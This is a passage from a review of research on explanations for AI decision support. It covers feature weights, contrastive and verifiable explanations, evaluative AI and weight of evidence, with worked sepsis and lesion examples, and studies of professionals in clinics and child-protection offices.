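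Rule-based and example-based explanations both led people to follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. The examples were clearly persuasive, which is unsurprising because each one reminded people of a past success. The rules' persuasive effect was barely significant, and only after excluding one participant who had followed the advice a third of the time.

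Röber and colleagues report a better result for counterfactual ranges. People who saw them estimated house prices more accurately than people with no explanation, and later chose more often to let the model decide. The researchers call ranges clearly superior to other explanations, but the differences between explanations were not significant. The model was also generally more accurate than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more would have improved their estimates. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, the ranges no longer affected how often people relied on the model.

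Examples have had no consistent effect. In the 2020 experiment on plates of food, people rejected wrong advice more often when they saw similar plates than when they saw a list of ingredients. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found the reverse with 274 people. Explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. None of the explanations they tested improved reliance compared with advice alone.

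The best result for decisions comes from selection. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with LIME's highlights on film reviews, which often included words such as "this" and "to". They asked people which highlighted words were relevant to whether a review was positive, trained a small model on the answers, and used it to turn the irrelevant highlights grey in new reviews. Other participants then judged 20 reviews each, chosen so that the model LIME was explaining was wrong on half.

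| | All highlights | Selected highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |

The first row follows from the other two. People rejected more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice, which is what an operator needs. The model was normally right about 80 percent of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, selection would raise their accuracy from 86.0 to 89.8 percent.

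The improvement came partly from task knowledge that a panel of people supplied and the model lacked, not only from having less to read. Greying out the words the panel thought irrelevant removed many of the model's bad reasons. When the model was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9 to 43.5 percent. A method that only kept LIME's largest weights would not include the panel's knowledge.

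The comparison involved only about 80 people. Selection did not help when two other groups all judged the same fixed set of 20 reviews. An earlier experiment with those reviews also found no improvement among 118 people, some of whom selected words for themselves. Lai and colleagues blame the fixed set, since mistakes in the earlier experiment were concentrated in two of its reviews. In addition, no group saw the model's answer without highlights. LIME's full highlights may have encouraged people to accept wrong answers, and selection may only have reversed that effect.

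Perceived understanding rose in every comparison, including those where decisions did not improve.

Selecting reasons by relevance would be risky for an auditor. If doctors judged the ward that ordered a blood test irrelevant to sepsis, and the software deleted it from the list of reasons, the auditor would miss the model's worst fault, its reliance on the ward. Lai's team greyed out words instead of deleting them, so readers could still see that those words had influenced the model.

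### What people learn

The account has its strongest support on learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates.

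A one-sided explanation listed all the reasons to choose pilates, such as its low intensity and group setting. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the foil, the alternative used for contrast, with a model trained on earlier participants' choices. For other groups, the foil was a random exercise or the participant's own initial answer. Everyone took a five-question test without help before and after the 14 assisted decisions.

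| | Correct on the final test | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations, after the researchers adjusted the test scores for how people had done at the start. The difference of 8 points is less than half a question on a five-question test, and nobody checked whether it lasted. People who were more willing to consider opposing views gained more from the contrast.

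Participants' scores on what they had learned were unrelated to how competent they felt. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) reports a similar gap among 85 participants at European universities. Those who used an ordinary AI assistant thought they understood the material well but learned the least. One of the alternatives was contrastive, but the one that gave hints produced the largest gains.

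Contrast alone is not enough to make people learn. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina gave people nutrition advice that was always correct, with contrastive explanations. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who received a recommendation and an explanation together did not improve. In the exercise experiment, contrast with a random exercise produced a score only 2 points higher than the one-sided explanation did. Most of the gain seems to have come from addressing a mistake the person was likely to make, although the difference between predicted and random foils was not quite significant. This fits Hilton's idea that an explanation should close a particular gap in the listener's knowledge.

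These people learned how to choose exercises, and the explanations contained facts about exercise that they may not have known. An experienced doctor would have fewer gaps in their knowledge of sepsis. The learning also didn't improve the decisions people made with the AI's help. They were right 56 percent of the time with the predicted contrast and 58 percent with one-sided explanations, and would have done better by copying the AI, which was right 71 percent of the time.

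### Whose foil, and which answer is right

In the insulin experiments, the only choices were a higher or a lower dose, so anyone who questioned the advice must have had the other option in mind. The explanations still did not improve decisions, and a defender of the account cannot blame the wrong foil, as they could for many of the other experiments. This result counts against the claim that answering the right contrastive question is enough. It counts less against the whole account, because people also want causes, and several participants complained that the explanations gave no causal reason for the advice.

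With more than two options, the software has to find out or guess which one the user expected (the foil). If the user doesn't state the foil, Winikoff's agent includes every factor relevant to any possible foil, which makes the answer longer again. A language model could try to infer the foil from the question, but according to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), earlier research had not examined whether language models and people infer the same one.

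In the exercise experiment, asking people for their own answers and using those as foils worked no better than using predicted answers. One reason may be that those who had already agreed with the AI got a one-sided explanation. People also disliked having the AI criticise an answer they had just given, which made them feel less competent and less in control. Earlier studies had found that people follow wrong advice less often if they answer first, but answering first made no such difference here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive. A doctor who was right to doubt the AI would face the same kind of argument.

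The exercise experiment could not show whether contrast helps people reject wrong advice, because whenever the AI's advice was wrong, the foil was wrong too. In these cases, the AI recommended the wrong answer that people were most likely to choose themselves. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing what happens when the foil is better than the advice.

An accurate contrast might then be very useful. Suppose the emergency doctor asks why her patient's readings indicate sepsis rather than the after-effects of a seizure. Lactate is high in both, so it could not be part of the answer, and if little else distinguished the two, the doctor could see that the explanation was weak. But the sepsis model estimates only the risk of sepsis and has no information about seizures, so it cannot provide this contrast. It can only be used to explain why the patient's score is high rather than lower, and lactate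 would probably come first in that explanation too.

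## Explanations that let the operator check the answer

The emergency doctor can use a list of feature weights to see what raised her patient's score, and a contrastive explanation to see why the score is not lower. She still has to work out whether the patient has sepsis, which takes about as long as it would without either explanation. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, think this is why so many experiments have had disappointing results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person check whether the advice is correct.

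Highlighting part of a source text lets the operator check some answers but not others. Suppose someone asks where Einstein was born, and an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. The operator can check the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose the AI labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The operator can discover that only by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

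### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Many problems are slow to solve but quick to check. Colouring the points of a network with three colours, so that no two linked points match, can require an extremely long search, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once. Fok and Weld compare this to a large maze, where finding the way out may mean trying many dead ends but following a drawn path is easy.

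When checking is that easy, even a poor model is useful. They imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery is right 80 percent of the time alone. With the AI, Avery accepts its correct answers and solves the rest unaided, and so reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent. Blake, who is right half the time alone, reaches 55 percent.

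Feature weights rarely allow this kind of check. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who spots that reason may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from the beginning, so the explanation has saved her no work.

Operators cannot check some advice at the time they must act on it. Fok and Weld describe an AI giving the same advice about two borrowers with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. If repayment depends on events that have not happened yet, no explanation can help a loan officer verify the prediction. Fok and Weld would therefore judge people by whether they follow the AI when it is more likely than they are to be right, rather than by how each case turns out.

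The operator also has to know enough to recognise a right answer. Fok and Weld take this condition from research showing that groups of people tend to adopt one member's correct solution when the others can follow the demonstration. A radiologist might be able to use a highlighted shadow on a scan to verify a diagnosis, but a lay person could not.

### Sorting 29 tasks

Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 tasks from published experiments. For each task, they record whether the explanation let people verify the answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

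| | Clear complementary performance | Unclear | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed checking | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow checking | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, which include two of Bansal's tasks, people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The fit is perfect, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks after the results were known. Two of the experiments gave people written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts. The table lists the arguments as impossible to check in the experiment that found no complementary performance, and as checkable in the one that found it. People in the latter experiment could question the AI, which may well explain the difference, but someone sorting the two in advance could have put them in the same row.

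The theory is more impressive where it makes predictions that could fail. Fok and Weld make two such predictions, which they did not test, about people using an AI's help to decide which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. If the AI draws only the route to the exit it recommends, they expect no complementary performance, because the other two routes remain unknown. If it draws the shortest route to each exit, they expect people to compare the three and do better than either the person or the AI could alone.

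### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had already tested a closely related idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain by checking. Following the advice takes almost no effort, so many people will do that if checking an explanation is as much work as doing the task. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance only when they make checking much easier.

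They tested this in five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and that path went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In the first study, the highlighted path made no difference on small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could solve about as easily as they could check the path. On 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the path followed wrong advice less often and were more accurate. The researchers had also predicted a benefit on 25 by 25 mazes but did not find one. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough.

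The second study gave people the same path in words, such as "left, left, up, right, down". These directions gave the same information as the highlighting, but people had to trace them onto the maze themselves. On the medium and large mazes, they followed more wrong advice than people who saw the highlighting, and did no better than people who got no explanation. A complete and accurate explanation can therefore fail to help because it takes too much effort to use.

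In a small third study, the highlighting turned blue from the point where the path crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed any wrong advice. However, software that can detect an illegal step could reject the path and look for another, so this version would rarely be needed in practice.

In the fourth study, people followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. This is reasonable, because if the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes and checking always leads to the right exit, checking adds an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. In the fifth study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to read.

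The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for three of the studies, and seven of the nine hypotheses were supported. This is much better evidence than a table of past results, but it comes from a task that suits the theory unusually well. The highlighted path is the solution itself, so people can check it directly, but there is no equivalent path to highlight for a sepsis model's prediction. A doctor using such a model has more at stake than 50 cents, which should make her more willing to check, but she also has other patients waiting.

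### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested three such measures, called cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them ask for it.

These measures reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the measures also made people reject more correct advice, and *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) notes that overall performance did not differ significantly. People also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that chose its software by a satisfaction survey might reject the most effective version.

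The forcing measures helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. This is a problem if the operators most likely to accept advice uncritically are the ones helped least. Forcing also doesn't make the answer easier to check. A doctor who has waited 30 seconds for a list of feature weights still can't use the list to verify the score.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller, whose survey of the social sciences did much to promote contrastive explanation, now thinks that decision support should often leave out the recommendation. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you the right answer and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster.

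Most explainable AI resembles Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation justifies the model's answer over the alternative. Miller proposes software that works like Prudence, which he calls evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software highlights the three most likely without choosing among them. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, and sees that the lesion's colour, its position on the back, some scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then look at melanoma in the same way.

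Miller bases this on research showing that experts usually think of a few likely options by intuition and then test them. In a study he cites, the trainee anaesthetists who did best quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

He recommends the approach for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to explore, which would rule out some of an emergency doctor's work. He also admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that weighing several options is unlikely to take less effort than considering one. The doctor can also get evidence only about hypotheses the software covers, so she can't test whether she is seeing the after-effects of a seizure if nobody built that hypothesis in.

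### Weight of evidence

To present evidence for and against a hypothesis, software needs a way to measure it. One measure, the weight of evidence, compares how often a finding x occurs when the hypothesis h is true with how often it occurs when h is false:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. By Bayes' rule, the weight is exactly what the finding adds to the logarithm of the odds:

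log(odds after) = log(odds before) + woe(h | x)

Suppose one lesion in ten is malignant, so the odds of malignancy are 1 to 9, and a pattern appears in 60 percent of malignant lesions and 15 percent of benign ones. The pattern is four times as common in malignant lesions, so finding it changes the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 percent. The table also shows the result when the pattern is absent and the effect of a second finding that is more common in benign lesions.

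| Finding | Share of malignant lesions | Share of benign lesions | Ratio | Weight | Probability of cancer, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern present | 60% | 15% | 4 | 1.39 | 31% |
| Pattern absent | 40% | 85% | 0.47 | −0.75 | 5% |
| Second finding present | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | −0.69 | 5% |

If the pattern and the second finding are both present, the weights add up to about 0.69, which doubles the original odds. The new odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 18 percent.

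A doctor can adjust such a sum using her own knowledge. The emergency doctor can set the weight for her patient's high lactate close to zero, because the seizure could explain it, and keep the other weights. A seizure can also raise the heart rate, so she may have to reduce that weight too. The weights don't depend on how common the disease is, so a hospital with fewer cases can change only the starting odds.

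Adding the weights works only if the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Suppose two findings each have a ratio of 4 but always occur together. The second adds no information, so the odds should stay at 4 to 9. Adding both weights gives odds of 16 to 9, or a 64 percent probability of cancer, when the correct probability is 31 percent.

### Testing evaluative AI

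Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used weights of evidence to test Miller's proposal. They asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation with the evidence for and against it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price categories, without a recommendation. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them.

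| | Recommendation and its evidence | The same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices made the best judgements and took no longer to make them. The second group did worst, probably because they could not tell which price the evidence was about. In a follow-up with 95 new participants, people in the same condition as the second group often ignored the evidence and relied on the features of the house.

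The benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose people behaved the same way with a model that was right in 80 cases out of 100. Compared with the first group, people who saw all the evidence would miss about five more of its correct answers and avoid about four more of its mistakes. Even if they got all four of those cases right, they would still get fewer right overall. On the figures in the table, the recommendation becomes the better choice once the model is right more than about 76 percent of the time.

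Removing the recommendation also doesn't protect people from misleading evidence. One house had a high price, but all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone who saw it chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reported a less favourable result. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The evidence was a set of SHAP values, shown as bars and described in text. In the group based on Miller's proposal, participants had to press a button to see this evidence.

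| | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The group that could request evidence had the worst average accuracy, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only four cases per person. This group was also significantly slower than people who had no help or only a recommendation, although its members did not report more effort. Only 63 percent of them opened all the evidence.

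The two experiments tested rather different things. Kornowicz's participants considered only two possibilities, so any evidence for one was evidence against the other, and they saw little more than an ordinary list of feature weights. Le's participants could compare three options. Neither experiment involved experts making the kind of decision Miller has in mind.

### Reasons written by language models

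Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to check than a chart. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that this depends on the task. They gave four groups of 20 students ten logic questions from the American law school entrance test, chosen so that ChatGPT-5 was right on six.

| Students saw the model's answer and | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
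|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| an argument written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| an argument written by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's own arguments accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, though they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. They beat the model's 60 percent, but no group worked without the model, so the experiment can't establish complementary performance.

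The result is hard to reconcile with Fok and Weld's table, which lists the written arguments in Bansal's logic experiment as impossible to check. It still supports their general idea if the model's arguments were clear enough for students to find the faulty step.

Written reasons did not help students solve visual puzzles, which show a grid of shapes with one missing and require the solver to work out the rule. In one study, 100 students were right 24.6 percent of the time alone and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent of the time with an AI's answer. Adding written reasons, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. In another study, of 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the answer. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same.

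Cohen and colleagues suggest that students had to translate the sentences back into shapes, which is hard. The written directions through the maze had the same drawback. But the written reasons for the puzzles came from a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes had trouble counting the shapes. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the task from the quality of the reasons.

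A model's written reasons, even good ones, may not describe how it reached its answer, because they are more text from the same model and nothing guarantees that they match the computation behind the answer. Fok and Weld think this matters little for a single decision, because if the argument is sound, so is the answer. People also often reach an answer by intuition and construct an argument afterwards. The mismatch does matter to an auditor, because written reasons that mentioned only lactate could hide a model's reliance on which ward ordered the blood test.

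### Written reasons or the sources themselves

A person can also check an answer against its source documents. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to evaluate an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, four of which it had judged wrongly. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two source documents on the same screen. Some also saw written reasons for the verdict, and others saw a written explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

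Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They used the verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong. Neither kind of written explanation significantly changed how often they relied on it. They named the documents as a basis for 68 percent of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen.

Written explanations led people to read less. Of those who had an explanation, 55 to 57 percent opened every document, compared with 83 percent of those without one. Skipping documents did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it would be riskier if the explanation were wrong about its sources and the reader did not open them.

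Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much the documents helped. Many people did look at them, whereas only 10 to 28 percent clicked on links to outside sources in earlier studies the researchers cite. Putting the text on the same screen may have made the difference. In early trials without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so they may hardly need the recommendation when checking is easy enough. The researchers therefore introduced a five-minute limit and asked participants about the AI's verdict instead of the claim.

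*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in competitive matches. Each team first answered without help, then saw the answers, confidence and written reasons of two AI systems. Accuracy rose from 42.8 to 81.7 percent. Picking a correct AI answer whenever there was one would have given only 77.6 percent, so the teams and AI systems together did better than either could alone, which is called complementary performance.

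The written reasons seem to have had little effect on whether teams revised their answers. Teams mostly revised because the two systems agreed (55 percent) or because of their own knowledge (35 percent), and only 4 percent of the time because of the reasons. An expert who hears the right answer to a quiz question may recognise it without any explanation. Teams switched away from wrong answers 12 percent more when the reasons cited specific clues in the question, but the researchers did not vary the reasons experimentally, so the reasons may not have caused the difference. Agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative 64.5 percent of the time.

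### Learning when to rely on the model

Operators may not need to check every answer if they learn which kinds of case the model handles better than they do. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments, in which 149 German estate agents predicted apartment prices and 200 finance professionals predicted whether loans would be repaid. For each case, they either made the prediction themselves or delegated it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. Beforehand, some saw charts of how each feature affected the AI's predictions in general.

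These people judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. They benefited mainly when the charts showed that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. This result shows that an explanation can improve how people divide work with an AI without helping them verify its answers. It doesn't refute Fok and Weld's theory, which concerns people who have already seen the AI's advice.

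People can also learn from results. As they played, the quiz teams found out how the AI systems performed. Over the rounds, their success at picking the right system when the two disagreed rose from 27 to 75 percent.

Most experiments on explanations give people no chance to learn from feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues reviewed the 74 studies in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

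The researchers measured, in standard deviations, how the person and AI together performed compared with whichever of them was better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse by 0.31 (95 percent interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, the pair did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One interpretation is that a list of reasons becomes useful once people have seen which reasons tend to accompany mistakes.

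This is a correlation across studies. None of them gave feedback to only some participants, and just 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks on which people and the AI are more evenly matched, as Bansal's team did. Berger and colleagues controlled for 12 other study features, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But the insulin experiment gave people feedback while they practised, and its explanations did not significantly improve their decisions.

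Feedback is also harder to provide in a hospital than in a laboratory. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn poorly when feedback is late or unreliable. The emergency doctor may have handed her patient to another ward before the test results arrive, and unless someone sends her the results, she won't find out whether the score of 78 percent was a good reason to treat.

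## What professionals ask of an explanation

In experiments on explanations, researchers usually choose which explanations to show people and then measure how good their decisions are. Other researchers have asked professionals what they want to know when a model advises them, and a few have watched professionals at work. Most of these studies are small and rely on mock-ups, and an explanation that people ask for may still not improve their decisions. But the studies show which questions professionals are trying to answer, and feature weights answer fewer of them than one might expect.

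Similar questions come up in hospitals, clinics and child-protection offices:

| What the operator wants to know | Feature weights | Counterfactuals | Confidence figure | Source evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What should I do next? | No | No | Only whom to see first | No |
| Did the model have the facts I have? | Partly | Partly, if I can edit the inputs | No | Yes, for facts on record |
| Is it reliable for this kind of case? | No | No | Yes, if tested on such cases | No |
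| How do I justify my decision? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Can I use it in the time I have? | If the list is short | Rarely | Yes | If it is one click away |

### What to do next

In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed a mock-up of a tool to 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists and social workers. The tool estimates the risk of viral failure, when treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. For each of three hypothetical patients, LIME listed the features behind the estimate. The participants thought aloud while looking at these cases, and the researchers then interviewed them.

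One participant did not need the risk estimate, because a patient's viral load already showed the risk, and said, "At the end of the day, I need something to intervene on." Some hoped the explanation would point to an intervention. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, that would be the problem to fix first. Another wanted percentages for drug use, missed medication and homelessness, so that a social worker could look for housing if homelessness contributed a lot.

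Feature weights don't show which intervention would help a patient most, though it is natural to read them that way. What raised the score need not be what harms the patient. The model was trained on patients' records, not on a trial in which some patients received housing. Homelessness might have a small weight because the model also uses missed appointments, which homelessness often causes. Housing could still be the most useful thing the clinic could arrange.

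Counterfactual explanations can also be mistaken for causal claims. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 child-protection staff in Colorado, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A model gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the child will be removed from home within two years. The screeners asked for "what-if" explanations of what could be changed to reduce a child's risk. The model could not provide them because it had learned correlations rather than causes. When the researchers built a what-if display anyway, screeners worried that colleagues would take it as advice about what to change.

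A risk score can at least help an operator decide whom to see first. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to list the patients who needed attention, but not to choose a drug or a dose. That choice requires evidence about treatments, which none of the four kinds of explanation in the table provides.

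### Whether the model had the same facts

The most detailed observations of operators at work come from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where child-protection staff have used a score similar to Colorado's since 2016. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing 13 of them. The workers often knew things that were missing from the model's inputs. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the inputs included the child's father, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so the staff overrode it. In others, a long series of reports had raised the score, but the callers seemed to be parents reporting each other during a dispute.

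The county had deliberately told workers little about the model, for fear that they would manipulate its inputs. The workers investigated it themselves by guessing scores in advance, comparing notes, and sometimes running the model with and without a particular relative. These handmade counterfactuals let them see how including that relative changed the score, which they couldn't learn from the score alone.

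Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues showed 12 of the county's workers ten possible redesigns in a companion study, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), though not everyone saw all ten. Eight workers saw a display of what information the model had and had not used, and six of them thought it would help. All eight who were asked about adding or removing inputs themselves wanted that ability.

A list of features would not have been enough for these professionals. Feature weights show that the model used a fact, but the operator has to see the source to judge what the fact means. When one example in the study gave "the mother's fourth referral" as a factor, a worker immediately asked what was in the report, since all four referrals might concern the same incident. One of the HIV clinicians wanted to know when an entry about drug use had been recorded, because it might be years old.

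Feature weights also cannot show what is missing from the record. Developers know which kinds of information their software never receives, even though the software cannot list every fact it lacks. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. The psychologists tried a model that uses questionnaire answers to predict which of four treatments a patient needs. All five considered it a serious limitation that the model did not use what patients had written in their own words.

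In the same study, an explanation pointed several psychologists to an answer they had overlooked. One invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights, but his total questionnaire scores were low, and they found his case hard to assess. The explanation showed that the model had relied on his "yes" to a question about having a phobia, which they could confirm in his record.

An operator and a model may do better together when they have different information. *Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, in which some child-protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 29 percent. These workers also became better at examining information that complemented the algorithm, and they directed investigations to children at greater risk, whatever risk the algorithm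 had predicted.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* describes a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster placements for the children with the highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The two trials show that a model can improve decisions in a field where many workers find its scores puzzling. They do not show what an explanation would add, because both compared having the algorithm with not having it.

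### Whether the model is reliable for this kind of case

Rahman and colleagues gave the intensive-care staff two alerts, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method's three factors did not include it. This disagreement did not trouble the staff much. Six of the 14 participants said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because the staff would examine the patient anyway.

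However, the researchers chose only correct alerts, so the interviews can't show whether conflicting explanations would help staff notice false alarms, or whether staff would be as tolerant after several of them.

Six participants asked how certain the prediction was or how it might be biased. The Danish psychologists had such information, and they relied on it more than on anything else on the screen. For each patient, the software ran the model 100 times, randomly switching off about 5 percent of its units each time, and plotted the spread of probabilities for each treatment as a shape that was narrow when the runs agreed. The psychologists often confused the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" but read the shapes correctly. One said that a case should go to the whole team if the shapes for different treatments overlapped too much.

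A narrow shape shows that the model's answers are consistent, but they can still be wrong. The psychologists also wanted to know how often the model had been right. The researchers had tested it on patients outside its training data and found an average accuracy of 79 percent across the four treatments, but they did not give the psychologists evidence of its validity in the interviews. The psychologists could therefore see which cases produced inconsistent answers, but could not judge how far to trust the consistent ones.

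A well-tested model may reliably predict something other than what workers need to judge. The Allegheny model predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home within two years. All five workers whom Kawakami and colleagues asked about this felt that they were judging a different kind of risk. One said that screeners mainly consider whether the child will come to harm soon, and that placement and harm do not always go together. Explaining a single score does not solve this problem, and a confidence figure could make it worse by adding precision to a prediction of something the worker is not trying to judge.

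Some operators doubt the whole system. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025) asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 lay people to choose where to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read notes and picked a place, then saw an AI's choice and made a final decision. Some saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw an explanation in text, charts or both.

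None of the explanations helped either group trust the AI when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. Officers who saw text and charts together reported more trust than the other officers (61 against 41 on a scale from −100 to 100), but this is weak evidence because an average of only three officers saw each version. The researchers decided in advance whether the AI would be right in each round, so the explanations may have contained nothing that could reveal a mistake.

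The quotation in the title, which suggests that explanations failed to overcome distrust, came from one officer who had rated his or her prior trust in predictive policing at 2 out of 10. The average rating was 7.2, and only three of the 12 participants gave 5 or less, so the study shows little about how distrustful officers respond to explanations. The officer still had a point, because if past arrests reflect where the police chose to patrol, a faithful explanation of one prediction will list those arrests as a reason without showing that they are biased.

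### How to justify the decision

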